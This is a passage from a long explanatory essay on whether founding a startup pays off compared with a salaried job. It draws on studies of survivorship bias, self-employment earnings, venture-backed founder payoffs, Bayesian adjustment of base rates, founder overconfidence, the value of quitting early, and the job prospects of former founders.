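The billion-dollar founders are more skilled than the average founder, but much less so than the founders who sold for $50 million.

Some real data look similar. Oikofuge describes a 2023 study by Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol of 49,000 Swedish men who had taken a cognitive test for military service. Average scores rose with later earnings up to about €60,000 a year, then leveled off and dipped slightly at the very top. The study did not single out founders or measure motivation or social skill, which may matter more than test scores among top earners. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) reports an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American music charts. When an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked between 40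 and 45 on average, while acts that peaked between 22 and 30 did better with their next one. This is closer to the engineer's question because it measures how well one success predicts another.

Heavy tails make survivorship bias worse. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated 50 firms, each with a 50% chance of being highly skilled. A firm's performance was its skill (1 or 0) plus a fixed amount of luck drawn at the start. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. When luck followed a bell curve, the share of highly skilled firms kept rising. When luck had a heavy tail, the share rose and then fell back to nearly half. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be highly skilled than firms that had survived 20.

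To reach a performance of 3, a highly skilled firm needs luck of 2 and a less skilled firm needs luck of 3. Luck of 2 is 12 times as likely as luck of 3 under the bell curve, so a firm that performs at 3 is probably highly skilled. Under the paper's heavy-tailed distribution, luck of 2 is only twice as likely. To reach a performance of 100, the two firms need luck of 99 and 100, which are almost equally likely under the heavy-tailed distribution.

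| Performance | Chance the firm is highly skilled, bell-curve luck | Chance the firm is highly skilled, heavy-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 3 | 92% | 67% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 50.5% |

Founders' payoffs have a heavy tail, but in this model skill adds the same amount to the payoff however large the luck is. Suppose instead that skill doubles the payoff from luck, and that payoffs follow a Pareto tail with a coefficient of 1.1. Highly skilled founders are then 2^1.1, or about 2.1, times as likely as the others to pass any high threshold, so the chance that a founder above it is highly skilled stays at 68% instead of falling towards 50%. On either assumption, a $1 billion exit is no better evidence of skill than a $100 million one.

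Denrell and colleagues find that the effect disappears if a firm's luck in each period is independent of its luck in earlier ones. Several successes in a row are therefore much better evidence of skill than one enormous success. The founder who writes the blog A Smart Bear started three successful companies, and later a fourth, but warns that this may be luck, as when one person in a crowd guesses several hidden cards correctly. If each company had the engineer's 2% chance, only 8 in a million people who founded three would succeed every time, so luck alone would be an unlikely explanation. If "successful" means something that one company in five achieves, one in 125 would succeed all three times. The later companies' chances also aren't independent of the first's, because a founder who has succeeded once finds it easier to raise money and hire people.

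Famous founders may therefore be poor sources of advice even when they are honest and able. The University of Warwick's summary of the 2012 paper gives the example of Bill Gates, who had access to a computer when very few people his age did, and whose mother knew IBM's chairman. Someone could copy all of Gates's decisions without having either advantage. In the paper's experiments, 58% of participants assumed that the most successful performers were the most skilled, even though they had clear feedback and a reason to be accurate.

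Skilled people may not give better advice either. *Top performers don't always provide the best advice* (Young, 2022) describes experiments in which people played a word game and wrote tips for later players. The best players' tips didn't improve scores more than other players' tips did, but readers rated the best players' tips higher because they contained more suggestions. Players had only minutes to use the tips, though, and a founder might get more out of good advice over several years.

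### What success stories can show

A single true success story proves that something is possible. One dropout who built a billion-dollar company is enough to show that founders don't need a degree, no matter how many other dropouts failed.

Success stories can also support the claim that a condition is necessary, because only a success without the condition could refute it. In the example of the 100 firms, every firm that earned 30 was bold, and boldness was necessary for earning 30. It doesn't follow that boldness earns more on average, because the average also depends on the losses. Supporting a claim of necessity also requires a fair sample of successes. If 30 successes drawn at random all share a condition, as many as 10% of all successes could still lack it. If a writer chose the 30 because they share the condition, the sample is no evidence about other successes.

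A necessary condition may still be no use in telling who will succeed. Krakovsky reports that Denrell tells students that all successful executives brush their teeth. To find out whether a trait improves a founder's odds, we have to know how common it is among all founders. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

P(success | trait) = P(success) × P(trait | success) / P(trait)

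where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose 60% of successful founders have some trait and the overall success rate is 2%. If 30% of all founders have the trait, it doubles the chance of success to 4%, and the engineer who has it should expect more from the startup than from the job. If 60% of all founders have it, the chance stays at 2%. If 80% have it, the chance falls to 1.5%, which is below the engineer's break-even probability of 1.76%.

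Lifchits and colleagues derive the same condition and point out that readers rarely know either percentage. Even a reader who knew both would know only that the trait is associated with success, and acquiring it might not help.

The classic studies of smoking compared people who had lung cancer with people who didn't, although a commenter on Farrell's post objected that medicine learned about smoking by studying lung cancer patients and ignoring the many smokers who never got the disease. The same design suits startups, because a random sample of 1,000 founders would contain only about 20 successes. A researcher can instead collect many successes, add a random sample of failures, and correct for having sampled the two groups at different rates.

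*A normative theory of luck* adds that copying successful people can be a sensible habit, since they are often better on average as well as luckier. Imperfect copying also produces new experiments that benefit the whole community. But the engineer would pay for such an experiment, and other people would get much of the benefit.

### How to check for survivorship bias

The most useful check for survivorship bias is to ask for a list of startups or founders that was compiled before the results were known. It might include every company that entered a certain startup program ten years ago, or everyone in a graduating class who founded a company. A list of companies that reached a late funding round won't work, because most failures are already missing from it.

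An estimate of the success rate should include the founders who have vanished. Suppose the engineer finds a list of 40 founders, of whom one got rich, 14 are still running their companies and 25 have left no trace. The success rate so far is one in 40, or 2.5%, but leaving out the 25 raises it to one in 15, or 6.7%. A list of 40 is too short to distinguish a 2% chance from a 1% chance, but it is enough to correct the impression that half of founders get rich.

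When a success story credits some trait, it helps to look for founders who had the same trait and failed. Big Think calls these missing cases "silent evidence", a phrase from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb. Descriptions written before the outcome, such as early interviews or funding applications, are best for this comparison, because a persistent founder may look stubborn after the company closes. If persistence was as common among the founders who failed as among those who got rich, it doesn't raise the engineer's chance above 2%.

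## Base rates and a person's own odds

A list of founders drawn up before anyone knew the results gives the engineer a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a whole group, or reference class. The engineer belongs to several reference classes: people who work for themselves, people who start software companies, and perhaps people with investor backing. The base rates of these groups differ enough to reverse the decision, so the 2% in the example depends partly on the choice of group.

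No single reference group is the correct one for estimating the engineer's odds. A broad group has plenty of records, but most of its members aren't doing what the engineer plans to do. A narrow group resembles the engineer more closely, but it has fewer members, and the engineer may not know in advance whether they will belong to it.

### People who work for themselves

Many of the figures on what "entrepreneurs" earn come from research on self-employed people, most of whom run shops, building firms or professional practices and have no plans to sell shares to investors. Hamilton (2000), in *Does entrepreneurship pay?*, estimated a median earnings shortfall of 35% for people who had been in business for ten years. They started out earning less than employees, and their earnings grew more slowly. Hamilton found that the gap was not explained by less able employees leaving their jobs to work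 for themselves. The estimate leaves out employees' fringe benefits, which would widen the gap.

Bhandari, Kass and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship*, found what looks like the opposite. They used American tax and social security records from 2000 to 2015 for 80 million people. At age 25, people who tried self-employment during those years had about the same average income as people who stayed employees. By 55 they averaged $134,000, against $79,000 for the employees, in 2012 dollars.

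Both results can be true because Hamilton's shortfall is a median and the newer comparison uses means. The tax records contain both patterns:

| Yearly income, 2012 dollars | Self-employed | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | $12,700 | $24,800 |
| Median | $29,000 | $41,400 |
| 75th percentile | $78,400 | $65,300 |
| 90th percentile | $193,300 | $100,100 |
| Mean | $88,600 | $56,400 |

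The median self-employed person earned 30% less than the median employee, close to Hamilton's figure, though this comparison doesn't match people by education or industry. The mean was 57% higher for self-employed people than for employees. Earlier researchers relied on household surveys, which had small samples and capped the highest incomes. Self-employed people with more than about $100,000 a year received 42% of all self-employed people's income in one such survey, but about 80% in the tax records.

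Bhandari and colleagues also studied people who had been self-employed for at least 12 of the 16 years. They compared each person's income with the average for employees who had the same education, skills, industry, sex, family situation and birth decade. About 57% of the self-employed earned less than that average. These people received 16% of all the self-employed group's income and averaged $37,800 a year, while the other 43% averaged $262,100.

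The 57% figure makes self-employment look worse than it is, because many employees also earn less than the average for people like them. Long-term employees' incomes are skewed too, with a median of $45,300 and a mean of $60,000. Business owners also under-report their income. When the researchers corrected for this among sole proprietors, using estimates from tax audits, the low earners fell to 37% of the group and held 10% of its income.

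Hamilton concluded that people accept lower pay because they value other things about self-employment. Bhandari and colleagues think such motives play a limited role, partly because the owners who seem to have them earn so little of all owners' income. New owners had also usually earned more in their previous jobs than similar people who switched later, so self-employment did not mainly attract unsuccessful employees.

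The disagreement is partly about whether to count dollars or people. The owners who earn most business income matter most for predicting how a tax change would affect that income. But explaining why a typical person becomes self-employed requires counting people, and low earners are either a majority or a large minority of the self-employed. Their low pay doesn't prove that they value independence, since some may have hoped to become top earners and failed. Dillon and Stanton find that the non-monetary benefits needed to explain people's choices are substantially smaller after accounting for their freedom to leave self-employment.

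Neither study describes the engineer well. The tax data cover only businesses whose profits appear on their owners' personal tax returns. Venture-backed startups are normally corporations that pay their own taxes, so a founder's salary would probably appear in these records as an employee's wages. The income figures also exclude gains from selling a business, which are the main reason to found a startup.

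Earnings also differ by type of business. *What the literature says about the earnings of entrepreneurs*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, summarizes a study by Levine and Rubinstein that separated owners of incorporated businesses, which are legally distinct from their owners, from other self-employed people. The incorporated owners earned about 50% more than employees, mostly because they were better educated and worked longer hours. People who moved into incorporated self-employment still earned 18% more an hour and 29% more a year than similar employees who didn't switch. Those who ran unincorporated businesses earned about as much on average as they would have in a job, but half of them earned less.

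The engineer would incorporate, so the 29% gain looks more relevant than Hamilton's 35% loss, but most incorporated businesses aren't startups either. Even the least successful tenth of incorporated owners seemed to earn more than they would have as employees, which 80,000 Hours itself finds suspicious. That result clearly doesn't hold for startup founders.

### Founders who raise venture capital

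The payoff data for venture-backed founders match the engineer's plan much more closely. But these data, in which founders received an average of $5.6 million and 88% received nothing, leave out everyone who tried to raise money and failed.

The chance of raising venture capital is hard to measure because nobody keeps a list of people who tried. Dividing the number of venture-backed companies by the number of new corporations gives a very rough low estimate. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) puts the number of new corporations at more than 50,000 a month, or 600,000 a year. Azevedo and colleagues' data contain about 4,000 venture-backed companies for each founding year, so fewer than one corporation in 100 would have raised venture capital. Most of the others never wanted it, and the two numbers come from different periods. An engineer with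 a software product and a serious plan to find investors has better odds, but we can't tell from these data how much better.

It is easier to work out what the odds would have to be. Let *q* be the engineer's chance of raising venture capital. Suppose that engineers who raise it receive the average payoff for venture-backed founders and the rest receive nothing beyond their salary. The startup then has a higher expected value than the job when

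*q* × $5,600,000 > $440,000

which means that *q* must be above 7.9%. Without the top 1% of founders, the average payoff is about $1.2 million and *q* must be above 37%. The true requirement is lower in both cases, because an engineer who can't find investors doesn't have to keep working for low pay for eight years.

### Founders admitted to Y Combinator

The highest estimates of founders' payoffs come from Y Combinator, an accelerator. Accelerators are programs that invest a small amount in very young companies and advise them for a few months. One calculation adds up the public valuations of Y Combinator's most valuable companies, which come to $561.5 billion, and treats all of its other companies as worthless. It divides the total by all 3,951 companies that had been through the program, and assumes that founders own 35% of their company and that each company has 2.3 founders:

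$561.5 billion × 0.35 / (3,951 × 2.3) ≈ $21.6 million per founder

The companies were 4.6 years old on average, so this is about $4.7 million per founder for each year of work. Different ways of weighting the companies by age, and leaving out those that joined after 2019, give results from $3.8 million to $9.9 million a year. Discounting future money at 12% a year roughly halves these figures.

Even $4.7 million a year is about 13 times the $350,000 a year that Azevedo and colleagues estimate for all venture-backed founders. The payoff per founder is 3.9 times as large, partly because it is before tax. Azevedo and colleagues also divide the payoff by 3.5 times as many years, because they count the years until a company ends, while the $4.7 million figure uses the companies' age so far. Most of the Y Combinator founders couldn't yet sell their shares, and many of the valuations dated from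 the boom of 2021 and early 2022.

The assumption that founders own 35% probably also inflates the result. The most valuable companies have usually raised the most money, so their founders own less. If founders held 16.1%, the median that Carta reports at Series C, the payoff would be $9.9 million instead of $21.6 million. The five most valuable companies account for about a quarter of the total, so a founder who barely gets into the program should probably expect less than its average.

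The most common objection is that Y Combinator admits only about 2% of applicants, and in some years fewer than 1%. If the rejected 98% all receive nothing, the average payoff for an applicant is 2% of $21.6 million, or $432,000 before tax and about $311,000 after tax at 28%, which is less than the $440,000 in pay the engineer would give up.

But some rejected applicants do build valuable companies. For applicants as a whole to break even with the job, the rejected founders would have to average about $131,000 after tax, and the data don't show whether they do. The data also leave out the work that founders do before applying, often for about a year.

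Admission depends on more than chance, so an engineer who gets in has learned something about their odds. Before applying, though, the engineer's reference group is all applicants.

### People who join startups

The engineer could also work for someone else's startup. In *Do Startup Employees Earn More in the Long Run?*, Sorenson, Dahl and colleagues (2021) used records of everyone legally living in Denmark to follow people for ten years after they changed employers. They counted any firm up to four years old as a startup. People who joined startups earned about 17% less over the decade than people who joined large, established firms.

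About half of that gap arises because startups hire people who would earn less at any employer. That half wouldn't apply to the engineer, who has the same skills wherever they work. With any base rate, it therefore helps to ask whether the group does badly because of what its members do or who they are.

The result also depends on the size of the startup. People who joined before the firm reached 50 employees earned 10% to 15% less than similar people who joined other firms, while those who joined later earned 2% to 4% more. Startups often fail, and their employees then spend time out of work. Sorenson and colleagues also found that people who left small startups usually moved to other small firms and rarely to the large employers that pay more.

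For the engineer, 10% to 15% of $115,000 is $11,500 to $17,250 a year, far less than the $55,000 a founder gives up. The engineer would also own much less of the company and so have little of the founder's chance of a large payoff. The difference between small and larger startups is unusually easy to act on, because the engineer can find out how many employees a firm has before accepting the job.

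### Adjusting the base rate for one person

Suppose the engineer decides that 2% is the right base rate, then finds a promising sign, such as early customers who pay without a discount. Suppose also that 60% of successful founders and 20% of the others have this sign. Among 1,000 founders, 12 of the 20 who succeed have it, and so do 196 of the 980 who fail. The chance of success for a founder with the sign is therefore 12 / (12 + 196), or 5.8%.

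Bayes' rule gives the same result more quickly in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (frequency of the sign among winners / frequency among the others)

The prior odds of success are 2 to 98. The sign is three times as common among winners as among losers, so the new odds are 6 to 98, and the chance of success is 6 / 104, or 5.8%. At 5.8%, the startup's expected value is about $1 million more than the job's.

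A founder without the sign should lower their estimate of success. Such founders make up 40% of the winners and 80% of the others, which halves the odds to 1 to 98 and makes the chance of success 1.0%. The startup is then worth $187,000 less than the job. People often count their strengths but forget to adjust for lacking the sign, even though four in five founders in this example lack it.

The engineer therefore benefits from checking for the sign before resigning. If they don't check, the startup is worth $60,000 more than the job on average. If they check first and keep the job when the sign is missing, they have a 20.8% chance of finding it and gaining about $1 million, an average gain of about $208,000. The check adds $148,000 to the expected value, so it would justify months of evening work.

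A further sign usually doesn't triple the odds again. Two independent signs of this strength would raise the chance from 2% to 15.5%. But if nearly everyone with one sign also has the other, as with a computer science degree and a programming job, the second adds almost no information. Signs already reflected in the base rate don't raise the odds either. A founder who starts from the success rate of venture-backed companies can't adjust it upward for having investors who liked the idea, since every company in that group had them.

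The same caution applies to a small group with an impressive record. Suppose 3 of the 50 people who left the engineer's employer to found companies got rich, or 6%, against 2% of founders generally. One remedy is to add hypothetical founders who succeed at the general rate to the 50. With 200 extra founders, of whom four succeed, the estimate is 7 / 250, or 2.8%. With 50, of whom one succeeds, it is 4 / 100, or 4%. The less success rates vary between employers, the more extra founders should be added.

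### How well anyone can predict success

These adjustments are useful only if people can recognize signs of success in advance. In 80,000 Hours' *Entrepreneurship* (2012), Carl Shulman, who directed its careers research, argues that founding a company is more like poker than roulette. Even the best poker players can't count on winning on a given night, but some players predictably earn more than others on average.

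Shulman's strongest evidence comes from a Canadian program that graded inventions on factors such as market demand and competition. Åstebro and Gerchak reported in 2001 what happened to about 1,090 of them:

| Grade | Inventions | Inventors who continued | Inventions that reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 91% | 50% |
| B | 45 | 84% | 15.6% |
| C | 204 | 81% | 15.7% |
| D | 657 | 51% | 3.7% |
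| E | 163 | 47% | 0% |

A grade of C or better was 3.1 times as common among inventions that reached the market as among those that didn't, so the sign in the example is realistically strong. Part of the effect is because inventors with bad grades were more likely to stop. Inventions with a B or C reached the market about four times as often as those with a D, but only 2.7 times as often among inventors who continued. Reaching the market is also far easier than earning $25 million, and the grades may predict great wealth less well.

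Shulman also cites the high test scores of the world's richest people and the degrees of accelerator-backed founders. This evidence is much weaker because it doesn't show how common these traits are among founders who failed.

Founders' own records provide another test. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, studied 8,753 founders of 3,796 venture-backed companies from 1986 to 2000, of whom 708 had founded more than one. They counted a company as successful if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. After adjusting for industry, year, location and other factors, the predicted success rates were:

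| Founder's record | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 30.3% |
| Failed before | 21.8% |
| First company | 20.9% |

Shulman's post uses figures from an earlier draft, which show a slightly larger gap. In the published version, an earlier success multiplies the odds by about 1.6, which would raise the engineer's 2% to 3.2% if the same shift applied. An earlier failure hardly changes the odds, so the experience of running a company doesn't seem to help much by itself. Even the small advantage of founders who had failed is doubtful, because those who then found new investors were probably better than most who had failed.

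Even a lucky first success can make a second one more likely, because, as Gompers and colleagues point out, customers, employees and suppliers are more willing to commit to a founder they believe is a winner. They think skill and reputation both play a part. Founders who had started their first company in a good industry at a good time were more likely to do so again, which suggests skill. Their next companies also did better than others in the same industry and year, which could come from the reputation they had gained.

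The success rates are far too high for the engineer to use. About a quarter of the first companies in this study went public, compared with about 3% of the finished companies in Azevedo and colleagues' data. The study covers the internet boom, and its authors say they may have found more information about successful firms. The comparison between founders is more reliable than the rates themselves, because missing failures would raise all three rates.

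Backing from an experienced investor also predicts success. First-time founders succeeded 20.9% of the time with an experienced venture capital firm and 14.3% with a less experienced one. The experienced firms may choose better companies or help them more. For founders who had already succeeded, the investor's experience made almost no difference.

### Founders' confidence in their own odds

Founders rarely adjust their odds downward. The clearest evidence comes from the spring of 1985, when Cooper and colleagues surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently started or bought a business. Half had owned it for a year or less. The owners rated their own chance of success from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10, then the chance for any business like theirs.

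| | Own business | Businesses like it |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 10 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Owners who gave 7 or more | 81% | 39% |
| Owners who gave 10 | 33% | 11% |

The survey didn't define success, so we can't say exactly how wrong the owners were about their own businesses. Studies from the period found that between half and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within about five years, but some of those sales may have been successes. The difference between the two ratings is better evidence. About 68% of owners rated their own odds higher than those of similar businesses, and only 5% rated them lower. Owners who had lasted a year may have had somewhat better odds than newcomers, though probably not by as much as the ratings suggested.

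At the average ratings, owners gave their own businesses odds of about 4.3 to 1 and similar businesses odds of 1.4 to 1. The odds they gave their own businesses were three times as high, as if the average owner had the sign in the worked example. An engineer who did the same would raise a base rate of 2% to 5.8% without any evidence.

Owners' confidence doesn't seem to be a useful sign of their odds either. Cooper and colleagues found that nine background factors linked to success in earlier research, such as education, relevant experience and starting capital, together explained only about 1% of the variation in owners' ratings of their own odds. Badly prepared owners were as optimistic as well-prepared ones. The researchers note that people tend to talk up a choice after making it, so the owners may have been less confident before they started.

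A 1999 experiment by Camerer and Lovallo seemed to show that overconfidence leads too many people to start businesses. Danková and Servátka describe the design and repeat the experiment in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (2019). Each participant had $10 and chose whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight winners. The winners shared $50 and every other entrant lost their $10, so entrants as a group lost money once there were more than five losers. In some rounds the winners were picked by chance, and in others by entrants' results on puzzles or a quiz about sports and current events.

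Camerer and Lovallo found that more people entered an experimental market when their ranking depended on skill rather than chance. The increase was largest when participants had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. These volunteers seemed to forget that everyone else had volunteered for the same reason. This mistake would matter a great deal in a startup, since other founders also believe they are unusually good.

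Danková and Servátka couldn't reproduce this result. Most of the original sessions had included only men, so they recruited 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence of extra entry. Volunteers who knew about the skill test entered less often, mainly because the women among them did worse on the quiz and sensibly stayed out. A second experiment, using addition problems, found no effect of skill on entry and no difference between men and women. This makes it hard to argue that the original finding holds only for men, so the original experiment provides little support for the claim that overconfidence causes people to enter markets. These results don't affect the survey's gap of 2.2 points between the owners' ratings.

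### Whether past success rates still apply

All of these base rates describe companies founded in the past, and success rates can change fast. Gompers and colleagues report that 52% of the computer startups founded in 1983 eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. An engineer who applied the 1983 rate to startups founded in 1985 would have overestimated their chance of going public by a factor of nearly three.

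Ordinary swings between good and bad years matter less than this suggests. If companies founded this year are equally likely to have a 3% or a 1% success rate, the engineer's chance of success is still 2% and the expected value doesn't change. Bad economic conditions at the start are also a poor guide to a company's prospects. Airbnb and Stripe, two of the most valuable companies to come out of Y Combinator, date from 2008 and 2009, during the financial crisis and recession.

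A lasting change would matter more, but the newest data can't yet show one. The July 2026 version of Azevedo and colleagues' paper includes companies founded as late as 2025. At the paper's estimated exit rate of 6.2% a year, though, about two thirds of the companies founded in 2020 are still running, and half of those founded in 2026 would still be running in 2037. The 2026 surveys of founders' salaries and ownership don't measure success.

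Missing failures may explain much of the difference between the older companies' higher payoffs and the rest of that data, so the difference is inconclusive. If success rates fell permanently by one eighth, from 2% to 1.75%, the engineer's startup would no longer beat the job, and detecting so small a change would take well over a decade of results.

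## The option to stop, and what failure costs

A fall from 2% to 1.75% reverses the engineer's choice only because every founder in the example works at low pay for eight years, even when the company has clearly failed after one. A real founder can quit and return to a salaried job. This option makes a startup worth more than a calculation over eight fixed years suggests, as long as the founder uses it and can still get a good job afterwards.

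### One decision at a time

Founders learn about their company in stages. Within months they may know whether anyone wants the product, and within a year or two whether customers will pay for it and investors will back it. They get each answer before giving up the next year's wages, so they can decide at each stage whether to continue. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, argue that nobody can know a new company's chance of success until someone has invested in finding out.

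At each stage only future costs and payoffs matter, because the wages already lost are lost on either path. After two years, going on for six more would cost the engineer another $330,000, so it has the higher expected value if the chance of the $25 million is above 1.32%. After six years, the remaining cost is $110,000 and the chance only has to be above 0.44%. A founder can therefore be right to continue after six years at odds that would have made it a mistake to start. This holds only if the payoff is two years away. If it is eight years away, the required chance goes back up to 1.76%.

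### The engineer's choice with the freedom to quit

Suppose the engineer can recognize 80% of failures after two years, and then closes the company and returns to a job at $115,000.

| Startup outcome | Probability | Savings plus pay plus payoff | Probability × total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after two years | 78.4% | $1,060,000 | $831,040 |
| Works eight years, no payoff | 19.6% | $730,000 | $143,080 |
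| Works eight years, payoff | 2% | $25,730,000 | $514,600 |

With the option to stop, the startup's expected value is about $1,489,000, which is $319,000 more than the job's. Without it, the difference was $60,000. The chance of success and the size of the payoff haven't changed. The whole improvement comes from the 78.4% of founders who fail and save $330,000 each by stopping early. The median rises from $730,000 to $1,060,000, so the typical founder ends up $110,000 behind the job instead of $440,000.

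The break-even probability falls too. Failed founders now spend an average of 3.2 years on the company, which costs them $176,000 in lost pay, while a successful founder still gives up $440,000. The startup has the higher expected value when

*p* × ($25,000,000 − $440,000) > (1 − *p*) × $176,000

and therefore when *p* is above 0.71%. The engineer's estimate of 2% could be nearly three times too high and the startup would still break even. At a 1% chance of success, which put the startup $190,000 behind the job before, it is now about $71,000 ahead.

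The option to stop also lowers the chance of raising venture capital that an engineer needs for the startup to be the better choice. An engineer who commits to eight years needs a chance above 7.9%, while one who gives up after two years without investors needs a chance above 2.1%. If the payoffs of the top 1% of founders are excluded, the option lowers the requirement from 37% to about 13%.

Stopping early risks giving up on a company that would have succeeded, and each such mistake costs about $24.7 million. If the engineer's test at two years also rejected 52% of the eventual successes, the option to stop would add no value.

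### What one year's earnings leave out

Many comparisons of self-employed people and employees use earnings from a single year, which produces two opposite errors. Suppose that every year 100 people quit jobs paying $50,000 a year to work for themselves. Ninety-five earn $20,000 in the first year and then return to jobs at their old pay. The other five earn $200,000 a year for ten years. A survey in a typical year will find 95 people in their first, failing year and 50 successful ones, five from each of the last ten years.

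| | One-year survey of the self-employed | Yearly average over ten years for everyone who tried |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $20,000 | $47,000 |
| Mean | $82,000 | $54,650 |

The survey's median is too low because it counts a bad year that is about to end as a permanent income. Its mean is too high because each success appears in ten surveys and each failure in only one. If nobody could go back to a job, the 100 would average $29,000 a year. Because they can go back, a startup has a slightly higher expected value than a job instead of a lower one.

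Manso (2016) models the same idea in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*. A person tries a business idea without knowing how good it is, sees the first results, and either carries on or returns to a salary. In this model, estimates from one year's earnings get both the average payoff and the risk wrong, because they ignore what people earn after they stop.

Manso tested this with the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, an American survey that has followed 12,686 people since 1979. According to Nordic Business Forum's *How Safe Is Entrepreneur's Livelihood If Failing in Business?*, Manso used data on 5,415 of them from 1980 to 2012. Almost 52% of their spells of self-employment lasted less than two years. People who went back to a salaried job earned almost as much as similar people who had never left, and people who had tried self-employment had slightly higher lifetime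 earnings than those who hadn't. Fortune (2016) reports that people who stayed self-employed for more than two years earned 10% to 20% more than their peers.

These results support the reworked example's two-year limit and its assumption of a full return to the old salary, but they come from a very mixed group. As InvestmentNews' *Who is wealthier — entrepreneurs or salaried workers?* points out, the survey counts a corner shop owner the same way as someone trying to build the next Uber. A software founder may have no sales figures for two years, whereas a shopkeeper has them within weeks.

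### Dillon and Stanton's estimate

Dillon and Stanton (2017), in *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, separated the two errors from the value of the option. They used a different American survey, which followed just under 7,000 men between 1976 and 2011. About 1,550 of the men worked for themselves at some point, and of these, 25% were back in a paid job after one year and 40% within five.

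The men who went back had usually done badly. Those who stayed self-employed for at least six years earned more, starting in their first year, than those who left sooner. The men could not easily have predicted this. Their earlier pay explained 44% of the variation in what they earned when self-employed, and adding their education, race, industry, experience and starting investment explained only another seven percentage points. Dillon and Stanton conclude that people mostly find out what they can earn in self-employment by trying it.

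They then estimated what each man could expect to earn from each choice over the rest of his working life. The table gives their results for 30-year-olds as yearly amounts after tax.

| Self-employment minus paid work | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| This year, comparing the men actually in each | −$2,026 | −$8,920 |
| This year, if every man did each | −$3,051 | −$5,141 |
| Lifetime, no switching back | −$3,139 | −$5,464 |
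| Lifetime, free to switch | +$391 | −$880 |

The first two rows show the errors from the invented survey. Looking only at the men who were self-employed that year overstates the median gap by nearly $3,800 and understates the mean gap by about $1,000. The last two rows show the value of the option to return to paid work. A man who had to stay self-employed would expect to earn 6.6% less over his life than in paid work, while a man who can go back expects to earn 0.8% more. The difference is $3,125 a year.

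A gain of 0.8% is small and could easily be zero. When Dillon and Stanton assumed that the variance of people's earning ability in self-employment was 5% lower, the gain became a loss of 0.4%. Lowering average ability by a similar step only reduced the gain to 0.6%. When people can quit, the spread of possible results matters more than the average, because they can escape most of the bad results and keep the good ones. The same should hold for startups, where the spread is far wider.

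Their model also shows how much depends on learning quickly. Their estimates imply that after one year of self-employment, a person should base about 77% of a forecast of future earnings on that year's result and the rest on what they expected beforehand. If the noise in a year's result had ten times the variance, the weight on that result should be only 25%. A startup with no revenue is probably closer to the second case, so two years may not be enough to recognize 80% of failures.

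### What failed founders do next

All of these calculations depend on what a former founder can earn. The most encouraging evidence for founders comes from *Failing Just Fine* (Amornsiripanitch, Gompers and colleagues, 2023), which studied the online resumes of 12,043 founders of venture-backed companies. It measures a job's seniority by how many years after college people typically first get that job title. A software engineer at a very large technology firm scores 5 and a lead software engineer 12.

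One study compared each founder with people who had attended similar colleges, started in equally senior jobs and, just before the founder left to start a company, held an equally senior job in the same industry. The jobs founders took after their startups were about three years more senior than their peers' jobs and paid about 20% more. Founders whose companies had failed did nearly as well as those whose companies had succeeded.

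The 20% figure is less solid than the seniority result because the researchers had no pay records and estimated wages from the typical pay for each occupation. The seniority measure is also imperfect. Common next titles for founders include "chief executive officer" and "mentor", so a failed founder who starts another small company may count as having moved up. The sample also leaves out founders who listed no later job. They make up about a quarter of all founders, but only a little over a tenth of those whose companies had failed or been sold. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues call the results "suggestive correlations".

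Having founded a company can make it harder to get hired. In *The Evaluation of Founder Failure and Success by Hiring Firms*, Botelho and Chang (2023) sent 2,400 applications for software engineering jobs and randomly varied whether the applicant had founded a company. Former founders got callbacks about 14% of the time, compared with 24% for applicants who had never founded one, a 43% reduction. At those rates, a former founder would have to send about seven applications on average to get one callback, instead of about four.

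Successful founders got the fewest callbacks, 33% fewer than failed ones. Success should have helped if employers were judging ability. Botelho and Chang conclude that employers worry about whether founders will fit in and stay, and a founder who has succeeded before may seem especially likely to leave. Older firms accounted for the penalty.

Kacperczyk and Younkin's *A founding penalty* (2022) reports a second experiment, in which employers were less likely to interview men who had founded a company, with no comparable penalty for women. In an accompanying survey, marketing and human resources professionals also rated male founders as worse fits. Kacperczyk and Younkin suggest that employers don't associate women founders with the traits that put them off male founders. The difference between men and women may not last beyond the interview stage. Smith School of Business' *How Much is the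 Experience of Female Founders Worth* describes a later study of founders' actual careers, in which women faced a steep penalty for returning to ordinary employment.

### Why the evidence on returning disagrees

Part of the conflict comes from who the founders are. Before they founded anything, venture-backed founders already held jobs 2.0 to 2.9 years more senior than those of people with similar degrees and first jobs. The comparison of later jobs corrects for that lead, but it can't correct for whatever persuaded investors to back them. In the experiments, the applicants were identical except for the company on their resume, so the results show how founding a company affects an application, separately from the traits of people who become founders.

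The jobs also differed. Botelho and Chang applied for entry-level positions, where an employer has good reason to doubt that a former founder will be content. The venture-backed founders had already held fairly senior jobs and were mostly looking for management roles where their experience was more relevant.

Former founders may also find jobs through their investors, customers and old colleagues, which often lets them avoid applying to strangers. Callback rates don't cover this route, because they measure how strangers react to written applications. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests corporate culture thwarts efforts to hire innovative candidates* reports that recruiters who would like to start a company themselves judge former founders more favorably.

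These explanations are compatible, but none of these studies tests them against each other. The engineer's position depends on what happens in the first two years. An engineer who raises venture capital and then fails can take some comfort from the resume data. One who never finds investors looks more like the ordinary self-employed people in *The long-term consequences of entrepreneurship* (Mahieu, Melillo and Thompson, 2022), which followed 16,542 Belgians back into employment.

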